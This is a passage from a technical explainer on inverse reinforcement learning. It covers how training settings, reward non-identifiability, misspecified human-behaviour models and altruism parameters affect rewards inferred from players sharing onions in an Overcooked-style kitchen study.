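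### Random seeds and stopping early

The starting weights come from a random seed, a number that fixes every random choice a program makes. The seed also affects which actions the policy tries while it learns. Oliveira and colleagues don't mention how many seeds they used.

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, point out that most IRL methods solve a nonconvex problem, in which the fit can get stuck at different answers depending on where it starts. They see this as an obstacle wherever robustness and reproducibility are critical. They return instead to Ng and Russell's 2000 formulation, which is convex, so a solver reaches an equally good optimum from any starting point. Several rewards may still tie for the best, but the researcher can state a rule for choosing among them, which is better than leaving the choice to the random seed.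 For a game with one chef and two places to put an onion, I think it would have been worth giving up the neural network for a convex fit.

The number of outer steps affects the fitted reward much as a penalty does. In the give-or-cook calculation with a fixed step size of 2, stopping after the first round left a difference of −1.36, the same as a weight decay of about 0.06 would produce. Researchers often stop early on purpose, because a partly fitted model has had less chance to fit accidents in the data. Hussenot and colleagues found that early stopping almost always improved the agent's performance if they had a reliable measure for choosing when to stop and the agent hadn't already nearly solved the task. But the stopping point also changes the reward values, which matters to anyone who wants to interpret them.

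Recent methods are still sensitive to these settings. *RIZE* (2025) sets target rewards for the demonstrations and for the policy's own behaviour, and adjusts both targets during training. In tests with five seeds on a simulated four-legged robot, the policy's target had to move very slowly because higher learning rates made training unstable. A poor starting value also hurt. The target for the demonstrations was much less sensitive to its settings.

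### When the policy has not finished learning

The outer loop's comparison of visitation counts is valid only if the inner loop has trained the policy properly. If training stops too soon, the counts differ partly because the policy hasn't yet learned to collect the reward, and the outer loop changes the reward in response.

Suppose that at every outer step the policy starts by giving away half its onions and gets only 80% of the way to the behaviour that full training on the current reward would produce. Its share of giving is then 0.1 + 0.8 × P(give), where P(give) is the share for a fully trained policy. The fit stops when this equals the players' share of 0.161, so P(give) has to be 0.076, and the fitted difference is −2.50 instead of −1.65. The partly trained policy matches the players, but an agent later trained fully on this reward gives away 7.6% of its onions, less than half the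 players' share. If the policy gets less than about 68% of the way, no finite reward can make the shares match, and the difference keeps growing until training stops.

The error can also make an agent too generous. If the bridge is hard to find and the half-trained policy rarely reaches it, the outer loop will keep raising the reward for being there, and a fully trained agent will then go to the bridge too often.

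Programs can reduce the problem by continuing from the previous policy instead of starting again at every outer step. A falling learning rate helps with this because the reward changes less at each step, giving the policy time to catch up. The choice of algorithm also matters. Orsini and colleagues found that PPO, which the Washington study used, needed far more experience than the three alternatives they tested to reach the same performance. Oliveira and colleagues don't report how much training each inner loop received. Doubling that amount would be a useful test of whether it affects the fitted reward.

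### Choosing settings without knowing the true reward

Oliveira and colleagues chose PPO's settings by population-based training, which trains several policies at once, each with its own settings. It periodically replaces the worst policies with copies of the best ones and slightly changes the copied settings. The settings can therefore change during training, which is useful when the reward is changing too.

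The method needs a score to decide which policies are best. Inside the inner loop, the current fitted reward is a reasonable choice, since the policy is being trained to maximise it. It would be a bad choice for selecting the reward network's settings, because doubling every reward doubles the score without making the agent any more like a person. A search for high scores would therefore favour large rewards. The Washington paper doesn't specify which score the search used.

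Hussenot and colleagues tested several scores for choosing an imitation algorithm's settings without knowing the true reward. For each of three algorithms on each task, they trained agents with 100 combinations of settings and five seeds. They then repeatedly drew 25 combinations, picked the one with the best score, and checked how well that agent did on the true reward. The fitted reward was a poor guide, usually worse than comparing the agent's actions with the demonstrator's in the same states. State divergence, which measures how far the states an agent visits would have to shift to match those the demonstrator visits, worked best. Using it to choose both the algorithm and its settings produced agents that performed about as well as the demonstrator.

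The onion choice shows why a comparison of whole distributions is better than the paired error described in the last section. Count a mismatch between giving and cooking as 1. The state divergence is then just the difference between the two shares of giving:

| Policy | Paired squared error | State divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooks | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Gives away 16.1%, like the players | 0.27 | 0 |
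| Gives away 38%, as with k = 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

Choosing settings to minimise the paired error would produce an agent that never shares, so it matters whether the Washington study also used its error measure to choose settings.

Hussenot and colleagues wrote their paper partly to object that researchers tune imitation methods on the true reward, which nobody has in the situations these methods are for. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) still chose each algorithm's settings by searching for the highest task reward. That is defensible when comparing algorithms on a known task, but it isn't possible in a study of generosity, where the true reward is unknown. *RACE* (2026) proposes a scoring method for a related problem, choosing which saved version of a robot policy to keep without running the robot.

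Copying settings from another study is also risky. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* tuned its two main settings separately for each task and data source. In a task where a robot hand moves an object, one setting was 30 when the demonstrations included a cloned policy's behaviour and 3 when they included people's.

### Assumptions about consistency and patience

Two further settings describe the players: their consistency (the rationality parameter β) and their patience (the discount factor γ). So far the example has taken β to be 1. In general, the odds of giving are e^(βd), and the fit without a penalty gives

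d = −1.65/β

Cooking appears to be worth 3.30 more than giving if we assume β = 0.5, but only 0.83 more if we assume β = 2. The predicted share is 16.1% in both cases, so we can't determine from these recordings which β is right.

The choice of β would only set the units of the fitted reward if everyone had the same β. Suppose two players both value cooking an onion 2 units more than giving it away. One has β = 1 and gives away 12% of their onions, while the other keeps mixing up the keys, has β = 0.5 and gives away 27%. A researcher who assumes β = 1 for both will fit differences of 2 and 1, and conclude that the second player cares more about their partner. The same error could arise between groups of participants if one group had less experience with video games.

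Weight decay makes β matter even for a single group, because the predicted share of giving then depends on k/β². At k = 0.9, assuming β = 3 instead of 1 has the same effect on the predictions as reducing the penalty k to 0.1, and the predicted share falls from 38% to 22%. A program that uses PPO may not specify β. If it adds a bonus for randomness, the weight on that bonus acts as 1/β, so an automatic search that tunes the weight also changes how rational the players are assumed to be.

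The fit also needs a value for the discount factor, γ. The Washington paper does not give one, and its "gamma" of 0.999 belongs to the learning-rate schedule. If giving an onion away has a value of zero, cooking produces its reward 20 steps later, and players give away 16.1% of their onions, then the discounted value of cooking must be 1.65. The soup itself is then worth 1.65/0.99²⁰, or about 2.0, if γ = 0.99, and about 13.6 if γ = 0.9. Both rewards predict the recorded behaviour exactly when each is used with its own discount factor. If the stove is moved so that the soup takes only 10 steps, however, the first reward predicts that players will give away 14% of their onions, and the second predicts less than 1%.

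It seems natural to use the players' real discount factor if one happens to know it. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a lower one often imitates better. Let γ₀ be the true discount factor, γ the one used in the fit, N the number of recorded state-action pairs, and R_max the largest possible reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value lost by following the fitted policy is at most

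(2R_max / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(|S||Π| / 2δ) / 2N) + R_max(γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ))

Here |S| is the number of states and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal for some reward at that γ. The first term is the error from limited data. It grows with γ, partly because many more policies can be optimal for a far-sighted agent, so the fit has more ways to match a few recordings by accident. The second term is the loss from planning with the wrong γ, and it vanishes when γ = γ₀. The total may be lowest at some γ below γ₀.

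The bound is too loose to use for choosing γ. With γ₀ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the second term alone is 90 R_max, and no policy can earn more than 100 R_max in total. But the bound's general shape matches the experimental results. Xu and colleagues ran two IRL methods, one of them maximum entropy IRL, on four kinds of grid world with a true discount factor of 0.99. They counted an error for each state in which the fitted policy chose a different action from the expert. The best γ was below 0.99 for every task and amount of data. When data were limited, the errors typically fell as γ rose, reached a minimum and then climbed steeply.

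Xu and colleagues chose the discount factor, γ, by cross-validation. They fitted the reward to 80% of the data with 20 different values of γ and kept the one that gave the fewest errors on the remaining 20%. This did nearly as well as choosing γ with full knowledge of the expert's policy. Orsini and colleagues also found the discount factor to be one of the most important settings, with values from 0.97 to 0.99 working well on all their tasks.

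A γ chosen this way is a good setting for imitation, but it doesn't measure how patient the players were. The fitted reward is also specific to that γ. With the soup worth 13.6, an agent with γ = 0.99 would almost never share, so that value is suitable only for an agent with γ = 0.9.

### Checking that the reward is not a product of its settings

The easiest check is to retrain every network with several seeds. If the two ethnic groups had the same underlying reward, the Latino group would come out ahead in all of five independent pairs of runs about 3% of the time (1 in 32). But this only covers randomness in training. Every run uses data from the same 300 players, so a quirk of the sample would show up in all five pairs.

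Shuffling the labels also accounts for chance differences between the sampled players. A researcher would randomly reassign "Latino" and "White" among the players, keep each player's traces together, refit both rewards and record the gap. If the labels make no difference, the real gap has a 5% chance of being the largest of the 20 gaps after 19 shuffles. That takes 38 extra fits, which should be feasible for a network this small, although the inner loops would take up most of the computing time.

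Fitting the reward with several weight-decay penalties, for example k = 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.9, and plotting each feature's value against k would show how much of the result comes from weight decay. A value that stays roughly level over a wide range probably reflects the players. If "other agent has onion" drops towards zero while the position features stay level, the penalty is determining which features explain the behaviour. The learning rate should be varied along with k, because Orsini and colleagues found that the best rate depended strongly on the type of penalty. With some penalties, or with none, the reward side of the system worked best at a rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's, and they suspect that such a slow rate itself acts as a penalty.

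The most informative check is whether the procedure can recover a reward the researcher already knows. Two groups of simulated players would follow invented rewards in the same kitchen, with the partner's onion worth 0.27 to one group and 0.08 to the other, and produce as many traces as the real players. The researcher would then fit rewards with exactly the published settings and compare them with the invented ones. Another pair of groups with identical rewards would show how often the procedure finds a difference that doesn't exist. In the give-or-cook example, a weight decay of 0.9 fails this test because it shrinks a true difference of −1.65 to −0.49. Collecting more traces wouldn't help, because the penalty applies to the average log-likelihood and doesn't weaken as the data grow.

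Passing a test with simulated players is still weaker evidence than it looks if the players behave exactly as the model assumes. On the two tasks where Orsini and colleagues could compare demonstrations from people and from trained programs, learning from the human demonstrations required stronger penalties, smaller networks and lower learning rates. People paused to think, and some of their demonstrations probably failed. Simulated chefs should therefore hesitate, press the wrong key and sometimes lose track of their task.

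## Why the same behaviour fits many rewards

Infinitely many reward functions may fit a player's behaviour in one fixed kitchen, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. This is true even if the researcher gets every setting right and records for an unlimited time, and the player never makes a mistake. More recordings of the same kind don't help, because they don't contain the information needed to tell these reward functions apart.

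### Zero, scale and shaping

The plainest case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell's 2000 paper gave an exact test of whether a reward r fits a policy π, which Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, adapt to two players. For one player it is

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a

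Here r lists the reward for each state, P_π and P_a give the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying r by (I − γP_π)⁻¹ gives the value of each state. The test therefore checks whether the player's choice leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action would, which is always true when r is all zeros.

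If the demonstrated behaviour is optimal under a reward function r, it is also optimal under 10r, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour earns the most. In a shared cooking task, a perfect player's behaviour shows how much the player values soup relative to other things, but not how strongly the player cares about any of them.

Maximum entropy IRL removes both ambiguities by assuming that play is random under a zero reward and more consistent when the rewards are larger. This works only if the researcher knows how consistent the player is. Otherwise, a change in the rationality parameter β can offset any change in the reward's scale, as in the last section.

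Potential shaping survives even then. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, its potential, and add the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose each move from state s to state s′ earns an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor and Φ is a function that assigns a number to each state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) with showing that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Along a path, the discounted additions are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. When they are summed, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the player starts and not on what they do.

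A kitchen with three states is enough to show the effect. A chef stands at the onion store, the bridge or the stove. At the store they pick up an onion and either give it away, which takes them to the bridge, or cook it, which takes them to the stove. Then they walk back. Reward A pays 1 for cooking and nothing for anything else. Reward B adds shaping with a potential of 2 at the bridge and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9:

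| Move | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Give the onion away (store to bridge) | 0 | 1.8 |
| Cook the onion (store to stove) | 1 | 1 |
| Walk back from the bridge | 0 | −2 |
| Walk back from the stove | 0 | 0 |

Giving an onion away and walking back is worth 0 under reward A and 1.8 + 0.9 × (−2) = 0 under reward B. Cooking and walking back is worth 1 under both. So under either reward, a perfect player cooks every onion, and a maximum entropy player with β = 1 gives away 27% of them. But anyone who compared only the top two rows under reward B would conclude that the player prefers giving onions away to cooking them.

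Cao and colleagues describe the full set of rewards that fit a maximum entropy player in one environment:

f(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The sum runs over next states, λ is 1/β, and v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward that produces the policy π. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so n numbers are undetermined. A kitchen with 320 states and six actions has 1,920 reward values, 320 of which are undetermined. The player's choices depend on each action's immediate reward combined with the value of the states it leads to, so the choices alone can't separate the two.

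The Washington study avoids part of this problem because its reward network takes only the state as input. Such a reward can't subtract 2 for reaching the store from the bridge and nothing for reaching it from the stove, so it can't express reward B. But even a state-only reward has no natural zero point. In a round that always lasts 60 seconds, adding 1 to the reward of every state doesn't change what the player would do, but it does change the sharing ratio. Averages of 0.2 on the path to the bridge and 0.8 on the path to the pot give a ratio of 0.25, which rises to 0.67 after adding 1 to both. In practice, something like weight decay or the way training episodes end will fix the zero point, and neither has much to do with how players feel about their partners.

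### Watching the same player in a second kitchen

Rewards A and B stop agreeing when the kitchen changes. Suppose a builder opens a hatch beside the stove, so that a chef who gives an onion away now ends up at the stove. Reward B still pays 1.8 for giving, but the chef avoids the costly walk back from the bridge. An agent trained on reward B gives away every onion, while one trained on reward A still cooks them all. (The 1999 guarantee holds in every kitchen, but only if the program recalculates the shaping from the state the chef actually reaches. The table has frozen the old kitchen into the numbers.)

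A researcher who watched the same maximum entropy player in both kitchens could therefore rule out reward B, which predicts giving 69% of the time in the new kitchen, while reward A predicts 27%. Watching a less patient player in the original kitchen would also distinguish the two rewards. With γ = 0.5, the walk back from the bridge matters less, and reward B predicts giving 45% of the time instead of 27%.

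Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two agents with the same reward have different discount factors, or face sufficiently different dynamics, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test for "sufficiently different". The test uses a matrix with a row of two blocks, I − γ₁T₁(a) and I − γ₂T₂(a), for each action a, where T₁ and T₂ hold the two environments' transition probabilities. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The 2|S| unknowns are the values of every state in the two environments, and this rank leaves one of them free, which corresponds to the constant.

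The condition often holds. Rolland and colleagues found that it held in all 100 of their randomly generated tests with 18 states and five actions. In a grid of 100 cells, it was enough to watch two experts, one whose moves were disturbed with probability 0.4 and one whose moves were disturbed with probability 0.2.

However, no number of players or layouts can determine the reward completely if the state includes something that changes regardless of what anyone does, such as the kitchen clock. A bonus that depended only on the time left couldn't be detected in the recordings, but it would also never affect a choice between giving and cooking. Similarly, Rolland and colleagues couldn't recover the reward in a grid with changing wind, but after watching four experts under different wind patterns, they could train an agent that behaved optimally under a new one.

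Restricting the reward to a short list of features also helps. In a model of company investment with 400 states, two environments were not enough to determine a general reward. But when Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), the same two environments determined the weights exactly. This result holds only if the list of quantities is complete.

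The Washington team also recorded the same participants in a second environment, the right-hand kitchen of round 2, but didn't use those recordings for fitting. Doing so would have meant assuming that people have the same reward when they are the disadvantaged chef, which is doubtful, and half the participants were receiving help at the time. It would still have been worth trying. A new partner also changes the dynamics that a player faces, and Villin and Dimitrakakis use this to identify rewards in groups.

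### How far a recovered reward can travel

All of these results assume that the researcher knows the players' exact action probabilities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a reward inferred from a finite set of recordings can be badly wrong. In their example, an agent receives a reward of 1 in one of two states. Its actions have no effect on where it goes in the first environment and a slight effect in the second. The rank condition holds however slight the effect is. But the reversed reward, which gives −1 in that state, fits both sets of behaviour almost perfectly, and an agent trained on it does badly in a third environment where actions matter.

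They replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle θ that measures how differently the two environments constrain the reward. If the experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the fitted reward, an agent trained on it in any new environment loses at most

ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2))

where η and σ are constants that depend on the task. When θ is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large. In simulations with 1,000 to 1,000,000 demonstrations per expert, rewards transferred better when the experts' environments differed more. The constants can make the bound very loose, so it is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting a loss.

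With recordings from only one environment, the guarantee covers new environments with similar dynamics. Part of the bound depends on how much the dynamics have changed, and extra demonstrations don't reduce that part. The Washington rewards all come from one kitchen. They depend only on the state, so they may transfer better than general rewards would, but nobody has checked whether the players' actions can steer between states in enough independent ways for that to happen.

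### Mistakes as random slips

So far the player has either been perfect or has deviated in exactly the way that the maximum entropy model expects. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that every IRL algorithm needs a model of how rewards lead to behaviour, and that no simple model can fully capture how this works in people. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model:

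P(a | s) ∝ e^(βQ(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then continuing well. Applying this model to people requires two assumptions. The first, that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, is plausible. The second, that mistakes are independent of each other, is much less plausible, since it means that someone who has just taken a poor route is no more likely to take it again.

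Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a commuter with three routes to work. Route B is the best, but the commuter has taken route A four days in a row. If the rewards are known, the Boltzmann model still confidently predicts route B on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan also tested the model, using the game's own reward, on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked in three kitchens. It predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing.

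They conclude that a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known can't be used to infer the correct reward from behaviour. This is a serious problem for the Washington study, since maximum entropy IRL is built on the same model. Some doubt remains, because predicting every step is harder than predicting where an onion ends up, and the players may have cared about things other than the score.

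### Preferences or biases?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer a player's mistakes along with the reward. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward and p is a planner that turns rewards into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and for any reward there is a planner that turns it into that behaviour.

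Take a player who cooks every onion. Each of these explanations fits perfectly:

- The player wants soup and plans well.
- The player wants to give onions away and always chooses the worst action for that purpose.
- The player wants nothing, and their planner outputs "cook" whatever the reward is.
- The player thinks only one action ahead and gets a reward for whichever action they in fact take.

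Recordings from other kitchens may not help, because the same four kinds of explanation fit whatever the player does there. Armstrong and Mindermann add that an agent with no way of choosing among rewards can't rely on a cautious policy either, because for any policy there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists normally do, can't distinguish a wish to share from a wish not to. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a reward and a planner together. By this measure, the reversed explanation is almost as simple as the sensible one, because it only adds two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner. The last two explanations are close to the shortest possible, because a program for the sensible explanation needs only a few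 more lines to calculate the player's behaviour and turn it into either of them. The sensible explanation is probably longer than these degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann give good reasons for this but leave it as a conjecture.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think this makes the problem hopeless. People judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that don't come from observation. Even the weak assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the reversed explanation. However, it doesn't distinguish a selfish player from a confused one, and it is hard to get much further without more specific assumptions about people. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human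 Models*, cite an earlier attempt to learn people's biases from demonstrations across similar tasks, which concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

Prior knowledge can come from other kinds of evidence, such as what people say, what they look at, or how they play when the experimenter has told them what to aim for. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that irrational behaviour sometimes makes the reward easier to infer, as long as the algorithm knows the type of irrationality. Wrongly assuming the Boltzmann model harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see far enough ahead to notice a more distant one. Under the Boltzmann model, this is evidence that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

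### Learning what mistakes look like

Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative applies the exponential formula to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ e^(βJ(π))

J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. In this model, a person chooses one policy and sticks to it, and is more likely to choose a policy with a higher J(π). A few observed actions are therefore strong evidence about later ones. If a person has taken route A for four days, the model predicts that they will take it again the next day.

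There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes the state and a list of random numbers as input. Each list produces a different policy, and training rewards the network for policies that are successful and varied. They then simulate thousands of games with these policies and train a second network to predict a player's next action from everything the player has done so far. On the Overcooked recordings, the second network predicted people's actions nearly as well as behaviour cloning, although it was trained without human data and had less than three minutes of play to adapt to each person.

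Such a model would mainly make repeated behaviour count for less as evidence about the reward. Suppose a selfish player gives away 5% of their onions and a generous one 50%. If every onion is an independent decision, ten kept onions in a row are about 613 times as likely from the selfish player as from the generous one (1.9 to the power 10). If each player instead chooses once, at the start, whether to keep every onion or give every onion away, with the same probabilities, ten kept onions are only 1.9 times as likely from the selfish player. Real players are presumably somewhere in between. Laidlaw and Dragan knew the reward in their experiments and left inferring rewards to future work, so it is not yet clear how much their model would improve that inference.

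*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes a smaller change by letting β vary from state to state, so a player could be precise at the stove and clumsy at the bridge. This is more realistic, but it adds another possible explanation for why a player rarely uses the bridge, so the algorithm needs more evidence to choose between explanations.

### How much damage a wrong model does

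No model of people will ever be perfect, and Hong and colleagues prove that even a slightly wrong one can give a very wrong reward. For any task with continuous actions and any set of recordings, they can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close as you like to the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The construction is rather artificial, since it changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the recordings.

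They also prove a more encouraging result. If θ* is the list of numbers that defines the true reward and θ̃ the inferred list, then

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

D measures how much the person's action probabilities differ from the model's, averaged over the states the person visits. c describes how sharply the action probabilities respond to the reward. The result requires that if an action becomes less attractive as the reward changes in one direction, it doesn't become attractive again as the reward changes further in that direction. It also assumes that perfect knowledge of the person would determine the reward, which excludes all the ambiguities above.

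Simulated players who were short-sighted, or who underestimated how often their moves would go astray, behaved as the theory predicts. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. An algorithm that assumed near-perfect flying had to infer the pad's position from these flights. As Hong and colleagues moved the assumed model step by step towards the way people really flew, the error in the algorithm's estimate shrank steadily.

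This is good evidence that improving a model of people is worthwhile, but weaker evidence that existing models are good enough, because the reward had only one unknown number and the researchers could build the better model from the players' own recordings. The finding in *Human irrationality* fits with this, since the Boltzmann model differs greatly from how a short-sighted person behaves.

### The player who never shares

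A player in the Washington kitchen who keeps every onion may be selfish. They may also not have noticed that the bridge can hold an onion, since none of the tutorial's tasks involved it. Or they may be too slow to spare one. A player with time for only one soup in 60 seconds needs all three of their onions and would score nothing if they gave one away, while a practised player with time for five soups would lose much less.

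*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) treats the environment's dynamics as part of the model of the person, which is useful here. The algorithm assumes that the player knows how the kitchen works and moves at normal speed. When either assumption is wrong, the algorithm attributes the missing gifts to the player's reward. Deleting the states in which players stood still also removed much of the evidence that they were slow.

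The error could be large enough to matter. In the give-or-cook example, the fitted difference was −1.65. Suppose that 40% of the onions belonged to players who hadn't noticed the bridge, and that the other players gave away 27% of theirs. The overall share given away would still be 16.1%, but the difference for players who knew they had a choice would be only −1. If players who hadn't noticed the bridge held 40% of the onions in one group and 20% in another, the fitted differences would be −1.65 and −1.29, and the groups would appear to differ in generosity when they differed only in what they had noticed.

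Changing the experiment would separate the three explanations better than a longer recording of the same round:

| Why the player keeps every onion | After seeing how the bridge works | With five minutes instead of one |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't care about the partner | Still keeps them | Still keeps them |
| Hasn't noticed the bridge | Starts to share | Keeps them unless they discover the bridge |
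| Is too slow to spare the time | Still keeps them | Starts to share |

The bot's gifts in round 2 showed half of the participants how the bridge works. Gratitude is a natural explanation for why these players shared more in round 3, but some may simply have learned what the bridge was for. A future study could show some participants a clip of two other chefs passing onions across it, which would teach them about the bridge without doing them a favour.

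## Separating a person's own goals from concern for the partner

Suppose a chef, Ana, often leaves onions on the bridge for her partner, Ben. She may want Ben to make soup, or she may like using the bridge, perhaps because it is closer than her stove. An observer can't tell these motives apart from recordings of Ana and Ben in one kitchen, because a reward function based on either motive predicts the same behaviour. The predictions differ once Ana has a new partner.

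Say that cooking an onion is worth 2 to Ana and that she gives away 27% of her onions. As in the earlier examples, giving must then be worth 1 to her. If an onion is worth 2 to Ben, two explanations fit equally well:

- Ana cares only about her own results, and using the bridge is worth 1 to her.
- Using the bridge is worth nothing to Ana, but she gives Ben's reward half as much weight as her own, and half of 2 is 1.

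Now Cleo takes Ben's place. Cleo has plenty of onions within reach, so another one is worth only 0.5 to her. If Ana likes using the bridge, she still gives away 27%. If she cares about her partner, giving is worth only 0.25 to her and she gives away 15%. Suppose b is the value Ana places on using the bridge and λ is the weight she places on her partner's reward. A researcher who observes 27% with Ben and 15% with Cleo can solve b + 2λ = 1 and b + 0.5λ = 0.25, which gives λ = 0.5 and b = 0.

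This calculation assumes that an onion is worth 2 to Ben and 0.5 to Cleo. If the values were 4 and 1 instead, λ would be 0.25. Ben's play gives evidence of how much he wants onions, such as how far he will walk for one, but he may be acting partly for Ana's sake too. The researcher therefore has to infer each person's goals and concern for others jointly.

### A reward with two parts

Villin and Dimitrakakis build this split into the reward function. In a game with n players, player i acts on the effective reward

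R_i(s, a) = r_i(s, a_i) + (λ_i / (n − 1)) × Σ r_k(s, a_k), with the sum running over the other players k

Here r_i is the player's intrinsic reward, which covers only their own results, and λ_i is their altruism level. Dividing by n − 1 averages the partners' rewards, so λ_i is the weight on a typical partner's reward. Jack Sawyer proposed this scale in 1966. A selfish player has λ = 0, a player with λ = 1 cares about the others as much as about themselves, and a player with negative λ wants to harm them. Pure teamwork and pure rivalry are special cases, as they are with two players. In a three-player game, everyone has the same effective reward if every λ is 2, and the effective rewards add up to zero if every λ is −1.

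A player's action can't change what the partner does in the same step, only the state the partner faces next, so λ affects behaviour only through the future. If Ana put no value on the future (γ = 0), she would act the same way whether she loved Ben or hated him, and no recording could reveal her λ. When γ is above 0, the estimate of λ still depends on the value of γ that the researcher assumes. Suppose cooking pays off for Ana at once, while Ben's soup comes ten steps after her gift. A researcher who assumes γ = 0.9 instead of 0.99 needs a λ about 2.6 times as high to explain the same gifts.

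### Noisy players who respond to each other

To connect rewards with behaviour, Villin and Dimitrakakis assume for their proofs that the players have reached a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). In a QRE, every player's policy satisfies

π_i(a | s) ∝ e^(βQ_i(s, a))

where Q_i(s, a) is the value of action a to player i, averaged over what the other players might do. This is the Boltzmann model applied to everyone at once, so each policy depends on the others. If Ben comes to the bridge more often, leaving an onion there becomes more valuable to Ana. She then does it more often, and the trip becomes more valuable to Ben. In a QRE, these adjustments have settled. As β grows, players make fewer mistakes and the QRE approaches a Nash equilibrium.

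In some shared tasks, a reward function can have more than one QRE, although Villin and Dimitrakakis also say that each has only one, citing a paper about competition between agents. Suppose the left chef has λ = 1 and must choose between cooking an onion, which is worth 1 to them, and leaving it on the bridge. At the same moment, a selfish right chef chooses between going to the bridge and going to the far store. The right chef gets 2 for finding an onion on the bridge, 1 for going to the store and 0 for finding the bridge empty. If the left chef leaves the onion with probability p and the right chef goes to the bridge with probability q, the left chef expects to gain 2q − 1 by leaving the onion instead of cooking it, and the right chef expects to gain 2p − 1 by choosing the bridge over the store. With β = 1, there is only one QRE, in which p and q are both 50%. With β = 4, there are three,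 in which p and q are both 98%, both 50% or both 2%.

So one pair of chefs can look generous and another selfish even though their rewards are identical, because the pairs have settled into different habits. The formula above holds in each of the three equilibria, so a researcher who knows the policies can still infer the rewards from them. Predicting policies from a candidate reward is riskier, because a program may compute a different equilibrium from the one the players reached.

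### What a second partner adds

Even a researcher who knows every player's λ can't fully recover the intrinsic rewards from recordings of one group, because the recordings can't rule out rewards altered by potential shaping (Villin and Dimitrakakis, Proposition 1). The shaping terms depend on the transitions a player faces with a particular partner, so a term that leaves Ana's predicted behaviour with Ben unchanged will usually change her predicted behaviour with Cleo. Recording Ana with a new partner therefore helps narrow down her rewards, much as recording her in a new kitchen does.

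Corollary 1 still assumes known altruism levels, but covers one player, Ana, who appears in two groups, one with Ben and one with Cleo. Ben and Cleo are different enough if they pass Rolland and colleagues' rank test, where the transitions Ana faces with each partner replace those of two environments. Villin and Dimitrakakis's printed condition leaves out one γ, but their proof includes it. If Ben and Cleo behave identically, adding Cleo provides no information, because the left and right halves of the test's matrix are the same and its rank is at most the number of states, |S|, instead of the required 2|S| − 1.

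If the condition holds and Ana is selfish, the recordings determine her intrinsic reward up to a constant. If she isn't selfish, the researcher could attribute extra reward to her in one state and cancel it by changing the rewards attributed to her partners there. Corollary 2 rules this out by requiring every player to appear in two groups that pass the test. For two-player games, three chefs working in all three pairs are enough. Larger games also need only one extra player and three groups, as long as the groups differ enough.

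Theorem 1 drops the assumption that the researcher knows the altruism levels. If every player appears in two sufficiently different groups, the policies determine each λ exactly and each intrinsic reward up to a constant. To see roughly why, suppose a researcher wrongly raises Ana's λ from 0.5 to 1. The fit now overestimates how much she wants to give, and there are three places to hide the error:

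- The researcher could change how much Ana values future states. The rank condition allows only the same change in every state, but the error differs from state to state.
- They could lower Ana's own reward for using the bridge. Giving has become worth 1 too much with Ben but only 0.25 too much with Cleo, and a single correction can't fix both.
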